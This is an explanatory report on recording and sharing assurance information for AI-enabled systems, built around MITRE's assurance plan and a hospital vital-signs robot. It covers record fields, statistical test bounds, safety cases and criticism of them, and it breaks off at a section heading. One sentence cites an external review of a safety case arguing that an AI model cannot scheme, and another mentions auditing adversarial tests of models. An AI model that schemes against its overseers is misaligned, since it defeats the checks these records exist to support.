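# Recording and sharing assurance information across an AI system's life cycle

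## What an assurance plan is and where documentation fits in it

An AI-enabled system is a system of hardware, software, people and procedures in which at least one part uses AI. Assurance means grounds for sufficient confidence that such a system, used within its defined scope, will do its job without unacceptable risk. Assurance information is what people need to reach that confidence and keep checking it. It consists of descriptions of the system, test results, lists of known risks, incident reports, and the decisions people made based on these. The people who produce this information are often not the people who later rely on it, and the system keeps changing after they write it down. Engineers therefore plan the record-keeping along with the testing, in a document called an assurance plan.

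*AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, presents one public model of such a plan and lists thirteen components it should have. One of these is "Documentation and communication protocols for recording, maintaining, and sharing assurance information", from which the subject of this report takes its name. The paper's worked example, a prototype hospital robot that measures patients' vital signs, also illustrates the basic terms.

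### Hazard, risk and the life cycle

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, takes its risk vocabulary largely from a military standard on system safety. A harm is an undesirable effect on people, property, the environment, society or the mission. A hazard is a real or potential condition that can lead to a harm. A mishap is the event or chain of events in which the harm occurs. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability.

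If the robot mistakes one patient for another, that is a hazard. The mishap occurs when a clinician reads the misfiled measurements and treats the wrong person. The risk combines how bad that mishap would be with how often it would happen. A single hazard can carry several risks, because the same mix-up can hurt people in more than one way.

This definition does not come with a formula. In MITRE's laboratory, interviewers begin the assurance process with a script by Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024), *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance (v1.0)*. They ask the people responsible for a system to rate severity and likelihood on scales, then read the overall risk off a grid. The result is a judgement, and a later reader can re-examine it only if someone recorded the reasons along with the rating.

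Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation and that someone has accepted. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two reasons for documenting it. Documenting residual risk forces the provider to think through what deployment involves, and it warns end users about problems they may encounter. Robbins and colleagues also expect some parties to refuse a residual risk that others have accepted, which they can only do if they know about it.

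The life cycle runs from design and research through development, testing, production, deployment and operation to disposal. Version 1.0 of NIST's framework is due for replacement. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence".

The word "assurance" has more than one meaning. Robbins and colleagues use "AI assurance" for the process of discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout the life cycle. Kapusta and colleagues use "assurance" for the grounds for confidence that this process produces, and the word has that meaning from here on. Both groups include effectiveness as well as safety, so a robot that harms nobody but wastes the nurses' time still has an assurance problem.

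Disagreement of this kind is common in the field. Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 50 frameworks and reports in *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)* and found many terms with conflicting or missing definitions. They identified 66 specific assurance needs in 11 categories, and had to place "transparent" in several of them. Two organisations can therefore exchange a record that both consider clear but have different ideas of what it guarantees.

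### Why AI strains ordinary engineering paperwork

In conventional software, programmers write code to meet a written requirement, and testers check the code against it. The documentation describes the software's behaviour fairly well because people specified that behaviour before they built it. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, so its design documents do not specify how it will treat an unusual input, and its developers may be unable to predict this. In NIST's view, developers can document AI work to the standard expected of traditionally engineered software only in the simplest cases.

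Testing fills only part of the gap. Kapusta and colleagues point out that testers often cannot collect enough data to cover every foreseeable use, and that small changes in a model's input can produce chaotic changes in its output. A test result is therefore evidence of how an AI component behaves under the test conditions, and readers need to know those conditions before applying the result to others.

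After an AI system is tested, gradual changes can make it behave differently, which engineers call drift. The incoming data may shift, or a sensor may wear out. Developers may also retrain the model on new data, and some models keep learning while in use, which Kapusta and colleagues treat as a kind of internal drift. NIST adds that training data can become outdated for the setting where the system is now used. A test report that was accurate in March can therefore be misleading by November, even if nobody has changed the software.

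Buying components from others causes a different problem, because a developer who builds on a supplier's pre-trained model (one already trained for general use) may know little about how the supplier trained it or measured its risks. NIST observes that the two organisations may also measure risk differently. Organisations that develop AI, in turn, often have no information about how their customers will use it. The risk depends on both the model and the setting where it is used, such as a hospital ward, which the customer knows better than the supplier does.

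Large organisations also divide the paperwork among their offices. Kapusta and colleagues describe defence reviews in which safety, cybersecurity and legal offices each follow their own checklist. A safety board might confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without asking whether manipulated sensor input could make it move dangerously, while security testers check only for familiar software weaknesses. The robot could then pass both reviews without anyone recording that hazard. Developers also rerun tests and write several slightly different reports to satisfy the separate offices.

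Some of these problems also occur outside AI. Sensors wear out in ordinary machines, and software firms have long bought components from other companies. NIST describes the risks on its list as "new or increased", but experts compiled the list without figures for how often each problem occurs. Still, the combination of problems is awkward for anyone used to approving a design once and filing the papers.

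### The thirteen components of MITRE's plan

MITRE proposes gathering everything people learn while assuring a system into one document, the assurance plan, and maintaining it until the system is retired. Robbins and colleagues call the plan both descriptive and prescriptive because it tells readers what the system is and what they have to do. Its users include vendors, government buyers, independent test laboratories and regulators. Ideally, the team starts the plan during development and updates it whenever new risks or issues arise.

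The components fall into three groups, which MITRE codes as PM (managing the assurance process), SC (characterising the system) and LA (life-cycle assurance, which means maintaining assurance over the years).

| Code | Contents |
|---|---|
| PM1 | The assurance process, tailored to this system, as a list of activities |
| PM2 | Resources and a timeline for each activity, with its review and approval |
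| PM3 | Who carries out each activity and who approves the outcome |
| PM4 | The organisation's AI policies and their consequences for the process |
| SC1 | The problem, the proposed system, its expected uses and limits, and its likely effects |
| SC2 | The requirements the team will assure, with reasons; each must be testable |
| SC3 | The risk assessment: hazards and risks, with harm and likelihood in testable terms |
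| LA1 | Documentation and communication: recording, maintaining and sharing assurance information |
| LA2 | Configuration management: keeping the right component versions and settings in place |
| LA3 | Change management: how to change the system, how to work out the effect on assurance, and which changes reopen the process |
| LA4 | Issue management: what to track, who is responsible, how reports arrive and how fast people must act |
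| LA5 | Monitoring: how, and by whom, the system is watched in service |
| LA6 | Verification and validation: the tests of requirements and risks, and the judgement of what level of assurance the system has reached |

The team fills in the plan in four steps. First, it discovers assurance needs and writes the four PM components along with SC1 and SC2. Second, it characterises and ranks the risks by rough estimate, which begins the risk assessment in SC3. Third, it evaluates the risks to complete that assessment. Evaluation may mean formally testing the algorithm, the integrated system and its use by real people or, early in development, only showing users a paper prototype to see what worries them. Finally, the team manages the risks by reducing, avoiding, transferring or sharing them, updates SC3 with the risks that remain, and writes the six LA components. If the result is not good enough,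 the team repeats the process.

The interview that opens this process produces records worth keeping. Ward and colleagues have the interviewer ask why each concern matters and classify the answer as direct observation, inference from experience, policy, or tradition. A maintainer who later finds an odd restriction in the plan can then see whether it came from an observed problem or from tradition. The interviewer also asks what could go wrong after deployment even if the system works as intended, and which concerns the team has already resolved, because these may become relevant again as the project advances.

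MITRE assigns all six LA components to the last step, including LA1, the protocol for keeping records. A team that followed this order literally would decide how to document its findings after spending three steps producing them. Repeating the cycle reduces the problem, but drafting LA1 at the start seems clearly better. The 2025 defence framework, which shares many concepts with MITRE's, has teams settle documentation standards before the first assessment.

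### The hospital robot

MITRE tried the process on five systems in its own laboratory, in investigations it describes as lightweight and rapid. Robbins and colleagues report only the robot investigation in detail. The other four systems were a policy search tool, a program that recommends courses of action, an augmented-reality microscope and a biometric system.

The robot takes a task from a clinician, possibly through a schedule. It drives to the right room, finds the right patient, measures their vital signs with a camera, without touching them, and enters the results in the medical record. The team wrote the PM components first and then described the system while building it. Some needs that emerged at this stage were outside conventional safety. For instance, patients and clinicians had to accept the robot, so the team treated wasting their time as behaviour to avoid.

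Only two of the risks the team went on to identify looked important. The robot could misidentify the patient, which would put one person's vital signs in another's record and could lead to the wrong treatment. It could also get lost, which engineers call localisation failure. This would typically do harm by delaying an assessment or treatment, and the team expected it to happen often. Evaluation confirmed both estimates, and the team changed the design.

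The team designed the software so that the robot could mistake one patient for another only if several unlikely, independent failures all occurred. MITRE gives no probabilities, but as a hypothetical example, if three independent checks each fail once in a hundred times, all three fail together once in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If one wrong entry in the schedule can make all three fail, they could fail together far more often. A maintainer who later merges two of the checks to simplify the code would need to know that the protection depends on their independence.

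The team added a separate positioning system, essentially an indoor GPS, to check the robot's estimate of its location. This limits the harm when localisation fails.

The team then repeated the process and found 58 risks relevant to assuring the completed system. The new parts could fail in new ways, though the team had planned for those failures to end without harm. It ran tests offline, in simulation, on the robot and with human participants, and concluded that the risks were adequately controlled, though it could still improve some components. MITRE built the robot, ran the tests and judged the results, and Robbins and colleagues publish no failure rates, so outsiders have to take that conclusion on trust.

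At the end of the pilot, the team wrote an example of the complete assurance plan, including conceptual solutions for the LA components, but put none of those protocols into use. The change management plan, for example, required a review and automatic tests before any alteration, with further evaluation where needed. Nobody has reported how that worked for a real alteration on a ward. The pilot is decent evidence that the process helps a team find risks and redesign around them, but it provides no evidence on whether the records stay useful once the system is in service.

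### What the other five protocols need from the records

Robbins and colleagues list the documentation protocol first among the six LA components, though they do not rank them, and give it the shortest description. The description does not specify which records to keep, what form they should take, or who should receive them. Still, the other five protocols would be hard to run without documentation, as one can see by imagining the robot at work in a hospital.

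Suppose testers have measured how often a hospital robot gets lost. Their figure holds for one version of the navigation software, one map of the ward and one set of thresholds. Configuration management is supposed to keep these unchanged, but if nobody recorded them with the figure, the hospital cannot tell whether the robot it is using has the same configuration as the one tested.

Suppose the hospital now replaces the camera. The change management protocol requires someone to work out how this affects assurance, which means finding every test result that depended on the old camera. The results for vital-sign measurement are an obvious case. If the robot also uses the camera to recognise patients, the results on misidentification are in doubt too, and only a link from the component to the evidence would reveal this. The protocol also covers changes to the system's surroundings. If a ward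 rearranges its rooms, the robot's operating environment changes, and the people who maintain the plan will not hear of it unless someone has arranged for the ward to tell them.

Issue management is already largely communication. A nurse who sees the robot enter the wrong room needs somewhere to report it, and whoever receives the report needs to know whether it describes an accepted residual risk or a new problem. Monitoring also depends on records, because a monthly count of lost robots means little without the rate that people accepted at the start. In verification and validation, people have to repeat a test if they can't find its conditions and result.

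Documentation also depends on the rest of the assurance plan, because without tests, changes or incidents a documentation protocol has nothing to record. Arrangements for sharing this information are also far from settled outside MITRE. In May 2026 more than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists two tasks as future work: sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users.

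### Seven roles and a changing owner

Robbins and colleagues describe seven roles and what each does when an organisation develops, acquires, certifies or deploys a system. They offer the scheme as an illustration and expect each organisation to draw up its own. The duties after deployment show how many parties contribute to the records.

| Role | Who they are | What they do after deployment |
|---|---|---|
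| AI developers | The contractor, vendor or in-house team that builds the system | Update the system as new risks appear; support the plan |
| End users or operators | The people who use the system for their work | Report incidents |
| Program office | The office that acquires and deploys the system | Oversees the plan and the maintenance contracts |
| Standards bodies | Organisations that set assurance standards | Revise standards and guidance using operating data |
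| Testers | Internal or outside teams that test the system | Test again when monitors ask; add findings to the plan |
| Regulators | Bodies that authorise deployment on the evidence | Review monitoring results; extend authorisation |
| Monitors | Organisations that watch the system in service | Track risks; alert the program office and regulators; update the plan |

The monitors start at certification, after development and acquisition, when they take over from the testers and have to understand which risks to watch. By then the team has made most of its design decisions and accepted most of its residual risks, so the monitors know the reasons for these choices only if somebody recorded them.

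Responsibility for the plan also shifts. The developers write it during development, and the monitors update it after deployment. In MITRE's example of a government purchase, though, the program office is best suited to create the plan, working with the vendors. Robbins and colleagues say that the primary "owner" of assurance, the party ultimately accountable for it, may change during the system's life cycle, while the other parties must keep contributing. In the same example, they warn that monitoring after deployment may need an explicit contract from the program office. Without one, a vendor that has delivered the system and been paid may have no obligation to supply the next owner with anything.

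## What an assurance record must contain and how it supports a claim

An assurance record is stored assurance information linked to a claim, a system version, a date and a responsible person. An assurance claim is a testable statement about the system that people relying on the system must have good reason to believe, such as "the robot files at most 1 measurement in 10,000 under the wrong patient". A file with no claim attached may still hold useful information, but readers have to guess what its author wanted to show.

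Engineers also produce many documents that look like assurance records. Suppose the team behind MITRE's hospital robot changes how the robot recognises patients. The development log records that a programmer raised a matching threshold on Tuesday. A test program writes a file with thousands of rows, one per visit. The hospital may also have a policy that anything entering data in a medical record must check two identifiers. A reader could study all of this without learning whether the robot now identifies patients well enough, or who decided that it does.

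Whether a development log counts as assurance evidence depends on how people use it. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) list version-control histories among the evidence auditors should request, because an auditor can search them for unauthorised changes. The log is then evidence for a claim about the code's integrity. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes an evidence repository in *Annexe 5*, guidance now under review. The repository holds primary material together with notes on how people manage and interpret it. An assurance record consists mostly of such notes, with links to the logs and raw results.

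### What each stage leaves for a later reader

| Record | Question it lets a later reader answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | Are we using the system for the job that people assured? |
| Data origin | Could the training data explain this behaviour, and did the test data resemble our patients? |
| Design decisions | Why is this part here, and what stops working if we remove it? |
| Hazard analysis | Did anyone consider this danger, and why did they dismiss it or act on it? |
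| Tests, including failed ones | Where does the system work, where has it failed, and how many attempts did success take? |
| Accepted residual risks | Is this incident something people agreed to tolerate, and on what terms? |
| Approvals | Who decided, what had they seen, and what conditions did they set? |

Model cards and AI bills of materials, which have fixed formats, gather some of these records into one document.

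Data origin is the row that differs most from ordinary engineering. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, many of them working on self-driving vehicles. In a modular vehicle, engineers can check separately whether the software misread the scene or planned badly. When a single model goes straight from camera images to steering, they have to trace a bad decision back to the model version and then to the data behind it, largely by experiment. A data record narrows the search for the cause but does not identify it. The interviewees also described teams that each owned a source, a model or a check, with nobody responsible for the chain connecting them, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but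 it is a good reason to name someone responsible for the links between records.

An assurance record should include failed tests, which teams are often tempted to discard because the next version has usually fixed the fault. A reader who sees only the successful run can't tell whether it was the team's first attempt or its twentieth. The record should also include details of the failure. Gomez and colleagues would have auditors read the full logs of adversarial tests, including the attacks tried and the model's responses, to check that developers fixed the underlying weakness and did not just block the prompts that exposed it.

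The same reasoning applies to hazards that the team considered and dismissed. If the analysis includes only the hazards that the team kept, a later reader can't tell whether the team ruled out a missing hazard or never thought of it.

*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register of privacy claims for institutions that train a model together. Each entry states what the institutions are protecting, from whom, through which channel information might leak, what they permit to be disclosed, what guarantee they claim, and what evidence they have. Where the honest answer is "none", the reviewer logs it as a residual risk. A blank field could mean that someone forgot to fill it in or that no protection exists, and this rule requires the team to find out which.

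The record of an approval needs to include any disagreement as well as the signed decision. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing committee minutes with deployments to find systems that went ahead despite a documented and unresolved safety concern. An auditor can't do this if the minutes contain only the decision.

### The fields, and a test for them

A sound record has ten fields: the claim, its scope, the system version, the method, the result, the assumptions, the known blind spots, the date, the responsible person, and the conditions under which the record lapses. The list combines requirements from several frameworks. Kotevska and colleagues, for instance, want each claim tied to a versioned workflow and a validity period. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, has engineers record the requirement for each unit of work, how the result will be accepted, the evidence acceptance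 requires, and what happens if the evidence falls short.

A claim such as "The robot identifies patients reliably" is not testable, because no result would contradict it. Adding a number helps only if the writer also gives the denominator, because one error per 10,000 measurements is very different from one per 10,000 patients if each patient is measured dozens of times. The version field should identify the configuration baseline, which is the exact set of component versions and settings to which the evidence applies. For the robot, that includes the recognition model, the camera and the matching threshold.

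Assumptions and blind spots are also easy to confuse. An assumption is something the testers have taken as true and the conclusion depends on, such as every patient wearing the right wristband. A blind spot is a situation the method could not examine, such as working in isolation rooms if the robot never entered one. The last field lists reassessment triggers, which are conditions set in advance that oblige someone to reopen the argument for the system's safety.

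An assurance record is sufficient if a competent person who was absent from the original assessment could use it alone to decide whether to accept the claim. A team can test this by removing the verdict, giving the rest of the record to an engineer from another group, and asking whether they would accept the claim. Stored files that the record links to count as part of it if the links still work. The engineer may reach a different verdict, but if they have to ask the original tester a question before they can reach any verdict, the answer belongs in the record.

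A benchmark score should be recorded with the version of the model tested. "The recognition model scored 99.2%" could describe any model the team ever trained, so an engineer cannot tell whether it applies to the model on the ward. A product name isn't enough, because a supplier can update a model and keep the name. If the test computer logged which file it loaded, someone can add the version later with a note on how they recovered it. Otherwise the team has to repeat the test. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors verify cryptographically that the model the developers tested is the one they deployed, which requires someone to have stored the tested version's details at the time.

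A record of a proxy task must also give a reason to think that the result carries over to the real task. Suppose the testers had the robot identify staff volunteers instead of patients. Even if they filled in every field accurately, the record would not by itself support a claim about patients, who may be asleep or wearing an oxygen mask. If the testers also write down why they think the result applies to patients, an engineer who was not there can at least examine that reasoning and reject it if it is weak. The same gap appears where the stakes are much higher. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that tests of behaviour on specific tasks were used to support a claim that dangerous internal capabilities were absent.

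A good result can also fail the test. Tan used AI in a structural analysis of an aircraft wing spar, with the acceptance criteria settled before the run. An AI-generated design program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt, and the calculated stresses looked favourable. Such a calculation divides the part into a mesh of small pieces, and engineers trust the answer only if refining the mesh barely changes it. There was too little evidence of this, so Tan's procedure referred the stress criteria to an engineer instead of passing them. Someone who saw only the stress figures would probably have approved them. An engineer who was not present therefore needs the acceptance rule and the date it was set.

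Tests in which one AI model grades another need an extra entry under blind spots. One of Gopinath and colleagues' interviewees trains a model on human annotations, runs it over the whole dataset, and treats an unusually large error as a sign that the annotation is wrong. This catches mistakes on a scale that human reviewers can't match, but it misses mistakes that the annotators made consistently, because the model learned from their annotations. A reader can spot this circularity only if the record identifies the grading model and its training data.

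The test can reveal missing information, which is a common enough problem to justify an hour of testing. A record can pass and still be false, because an absent engineer cannot detect invented results from the record alone and may share the writer's mistaken beliefs about how the ward works.

### A record for the robot

The record below concerns the risk of mistaken identity from MITRE's pilot. Every figure and operational detail in it is invented.

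| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot files at most 1 measurement in 10,000 under the wrong patient |
| Scope | Adults on two general wards, day and night, on visits from the hospital's scheduling system |
| System version | Robot software 3.2, with the recognition model, thresholds, camera and records interface in baseline 3.2-B |
| Method | 30,000 supervised visits, a total the testers set in advance; visits match the wards' mix of patients and hours; a nurse checks each identity without seeing the robot's answer |
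| Result | No measurement under the wrong patient; 95% upper bound on the error rate about 1 in 10,000; no other trials on this version |
| Assumptions | Trials are independent and representative; the nurse catches every wrong identity; the configuration stayed the same |
| Known blind spots | No isolation rooms; no network failures; no two patients with the same name in one room |
| Date | 14 September 2026 |
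| Responsible person | The hospital's head of device testing, by name, with a named deputy |
| Lapses when | Anyone changes a component in the baseline, the robot moves to another ward, or staff confirm a misfiled measurement |

Let p be the probability that the robot files a measurement under the wrong patient. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Tan cites the same rule of thumb. With n = 30,000, the bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000.

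Without the rounding, the bound is about 1 in 10,014, so the evidence only just supports the claim. The claim requires at least 29,956 clean trials at this level of confidence, so if someone later discards 45 of the 30,000 visits because of a faulty clock, the record no longer supports it. A single error among the 30,000 would have raised the bound to roughly 1 in 6,300, and the team would have needed about 47,400 trials in total, with no further errors.

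The 95% figure means that if the true error rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, a run this long without errors would happen less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true, which would also depend on what people believed before the test. Errors can still happen even if the claim is true. If the robots took 500 measurements a day at an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, they would misfile one about every 20 days. Someone has to accept that residual risk, and they should see it described this way.

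Most of the difficulty is in the assumptions. Suppose the 30,000 visits involved 300 patients, with 100 visits each, and the robot confuses certain patients every time and never confuses the others. The testers then have only 300 independent observations, and the bound is 3/300, or 1 in 100. Real trials would fall somewhere between this case and fully independent visits, so the record must give the number of patients as well as the number of visits. The table above omits the number of patients, so it fails the absent-engineer test.

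Unrepresentative trials can undermine a claim just as badly. Suppose 20% of real measurements happen at night but only 2% of the trials did. The night-time evidence is then 600 clean trials, which support an upper bound of only 1 in 200 on the rate of wrong entries at night. If the true rate were that high, night measurements alone would produce one wrong entry per 1,000 measurements overall, ten times the claimed rate. The method field therefore needs to give the actual counts by shift and type of patient, not just the testers' opinion that the trials were representative.

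The calculation also depends on the nurse. If nurses catch only 90% of wrong identities, the bound rises to about 1 in 9,000 and no longer supports the claim. It would be worse if the nurse and the robot relied on the same wristband. If an admissions clerk put the wrong band on a patient, both would accept the wrong name, and no number of trials would reveal the problem.

The record must also account for every trial. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) points out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if the testers ignore failures. It replaces the claim "passed N tests" with the claim that the system met N successive demands without failure and had no other failures. If the robot's true error rate is 1 in 10,000, it has about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. A team that made ten separate attempts would have about a 40% chance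 of at least one such run, and could report it without saying anything false. Restarting after a repair is legitimate, but the count then restarts at zero because the repaired robot has a different configuration.

### Joining records into an assurance case

Showing that the robot is fit for a ward requires more than one good record about patient identity. An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a claim is true. If the claim is about safety, the argument is also called a safety case. Kapusta and colleagues use a single top-level claim, that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk. They call a system "assured" only when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in this claim and have accepted the case for it.

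Most authors break the top claim into smaller ones, and break those down again, until they can support each directly with evidence. Many draw the result in goal structuring notation (GSN), a diagram in which rectangles hold claims, parallelograms hold the strategy for supporting them, and circles hold evidence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump as an example. It begins with the claim that the pump "is adequately safe for routine use" and defines the terms. The design document specifies which pump, the user's guide specifies routine use, and "adequately safe" means that every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The strategy is to address each hazard in turn, so there is one smaller claim for each hazard in the log: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection.

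In the robot's diagram, the claim about misfiled measurements would appear under the hazard of mistaken identity, with the record of 30,000 trials as its evidence. The record's scope and version would appear beside the claim as context. Anyone who changes the camera could trace upwards from the record to see which claims the change puts in doubt.

In arguments of this kind, the evidence may not fully support the conclusion. For example, controlling every listed hazard makes the pump safe only if the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method is the best-known attempt to make these steps stricter, want the smaller claims to guarantee the larger one wherever possible. An author who argues hazard by hazard must therefore also claim that no important hazard is missing, and support that claim separately. MITRE's team found 58 relevant risks in the completed robot, and a reader should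 ask what shows that there were no others. If the author cannot fully justify the step from evidence to conclusion, they must acknowledge what is missing.

Bloomfield and Rushby also require evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure they discuss compares the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

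A clean run of 30,000 independent trials has about a 74% chance if the robot's true error rate is 1 in 100,000, but only a 0.25% chance if the rate is 1 in 5,000. The measure for those two possibilities is about 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. If the nurse's check cannot detect wrong identities at all, a clean run is equally likely either way and the measure is zero, however many trials the team ran. Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend calculating the measure in most cases. They think asking the question informally already catches a lot of weak evidence.

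A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a claim, its evidence or the step between them. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself, as a ward audit would if it found one misfiled measurement in every 2,000. An undercutting defeater removes the reason for believing the claim, though the claim may still be true. This would happen if the nurse and the robot turned out to have relied on the same wristband. Engineers usually have to change the robot to answer a rebutting defeater, but may only need a better test to answer an undercutting one.

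Hawkins has developers look for such challenges at every level of the argument while they are still building it. For the pump, one challenge is that users might modify the device, and the developers answer with tests showing that it is tamper-proof. Another is that patients might not use the pump as the guide describes. Developers can't settle that through design, so the hospital has to supply training records and audits later. A third is that the pump's materials might cause allergic reactions, as some materials in earlier pumps did. That hazard was missing from the log, so the developers add it, along with a new claim. Hawkins keeps a record of answered challenges but leaves them out of the main diagram because they would make the argument hard to follow.

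Defeaters need records too, because a note saying "challenge resolved" would fail the absent-engineer test. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 things to document about each defeater. These include how it was found and in which version, the expertise of the people involved, the reasons for taking it seriously or dismissing it, the risk left after mitigation, and what should trigger another review. The proposal is sensible, but they have tried it only on two case studies of their own and have not yet studied other people using it.

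An assurance case can be unsound even when every record in it is sound. In a hypothetical example from Kotevska and colleagues, a hospital trains a model jointly with other institutions. Its raw patient records never leave its own systems, the server cannot read its contributions, and the finished model passes its release tests. Each of these privacy claims is true, so reviewers who checked the mechanisms separately would approve them all. But a partner could still infer when a particular hospital took part by combining the timing of the training rounds with the public list of members. Reviewers will look for evidence about the mechanisms in combination only if someone has written a claim about it.

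Doubts also accumulate as a case grows. If the top claim needs 20 independent claims to be true and people hold each with 99% confidence, their confidence in the top claim should be only about 82%. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review by Graydon and Holloway of 12 more elaborate methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from every method by altering its inventors' own examples. A single confidence score for the whole robot would therefore be less useful to the absent engineer than the list of claims and open doubts.

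### The objection that authors look for confirmation

The most serious criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them are prone to confirmation bias. A team that sets out to show that its system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and other papers. She wants developers to try to show how the system could become unsafe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) concludes from earlier research that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

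Critics often point to the loss of a British Nimrod reconnaissance plane, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry and published the *Nimrod Review* in 2009, later described the aircraft's safety case in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The original manufacturers wrote the safety case over four years without involving the engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft, very few of whom even knew it existed. About 40% of the risks were not properly closed or mitigated, including the one that destroyed the plane. Officials signed off the safety case during a slide presentation.

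The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case began by believing that an aircraft with a long record of flying was safe. An outside company acted as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, but the fatal risk was still missed. The size of the document made things worse. *DesCert* (2022), a work on designing systems for certification, observes that the case drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel and sources of ignition must not meet outside the combustion chamber. Haddon-Cave also warns about GSN diagrams, some of which were several yards long and gave readers false comfort through their complexity.

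People disagree about what the Nimrod accident shows about safety cases. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* presents their use as a major contributor to the loss, citing the inquiry's phrase about a "culture of paper safety". Haddon-Cave lists the safety case as one of seven factors, along with poor design, ageing equipment and decades of tolerated fuel leaks. He calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and giving front-line operators a major role in writing them. Haddon-Cave (2009) confirmed in *Nimrod Review*, a public statement, that the Ministry of Defence had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

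The inquiry also concluded that a carefully prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft. That may well be right, since a careful review could have found the hot pipe. But it is a somewhat weak defence of the method, because anyone can call a safety case badly done if it missed the fatal danger. Nimrod shows that a bad safety case can reassure people who ought to worry, but we can't tell from it whether the same organisation would have done better with a checklist.

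Habli, Alexander and Hawkins discuss that comparison in *Safety Cases*. They reject some criticisms outright, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They want to know whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in which settings. They judge the existing evidence to be poor, as it consists mostly of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. They add that nobody has settled whether most other safety activities work either, because effectiveness is very hard to measure.

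Other regimes may suffer from the same bias. On a system-safety mailing list, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why the representatives who approve designs in civil aviation would not suffer from it "in spades". An inspector with a checklist can also want the design to pass. This is a fair objection to simply replacing safety cases with prescriptive rules, but it does not reduce the bias.

Recording defeaters is a more constructive answer. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team build a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. That team's task is easier because one strong defeater is enough. Outside reviewers help too, but they usually get involved late and visit only occasionally, so Hawkins wants developers to challenge themselves from the beginning. However, developers who want the robot to succeed would then be choosing the objections, and they can fill a file with weak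 ones that they know how to answer. It seems wiser to let nurses and maintenance staff, who have less invested in the design, propose some of the challenges, and to set the pass criteria before any results arrive.

All of these remedies improve the documents, but the documents can still differ from what happens on the ward. Haddon-Cave cites evidence to the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry from a former railway inspector, who complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground. An absent engineer who makes a decision again from a record has the same limitation. For the robot, somebody also has to be on the ward at three in the morning to check whose file the measurements go into.

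## Model cards, bills of materials and technical files

When a hospital is thinking of buying the robot, its managers want a few pages on what the robot is for and how well it works, and its security staff want a searchable parts list. Neither group is likely to start with the record of 30,000 supervised visits. A regulator will want the full file. Researchers, standards groups and lawmakers have designed different documents for these readers.

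| Format | Main readers | Contents | Usual omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet for a dataset | People deciding whether to use the data | Purpose, composition, collection, maintenance | How a model trained on the data behaves |
| Model card | Developers choosing a model | Intended use, test results, limits | The rest of the system and the place where it will work |
| System card | Customers, researchers, the public | Risks and mitigations of a whole AI service | Evidence that readers can check for themselves |
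| AI bill of materials | Security and purchasing staff, and their software | Models, datasets, software, suppliers, versions, licences | Whether the parts work safely together |
| Annex IV file (EU) | Regulators and official assessors | Design, data, tests, risk management, changes, monitoring | An argument connecting the tests to the hazards |
| Annex XI file (EU) | Regulators of general-purpose models | Training, data, computing power, energy use | The systems that customers build with the model |

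### From datasheets to system cards

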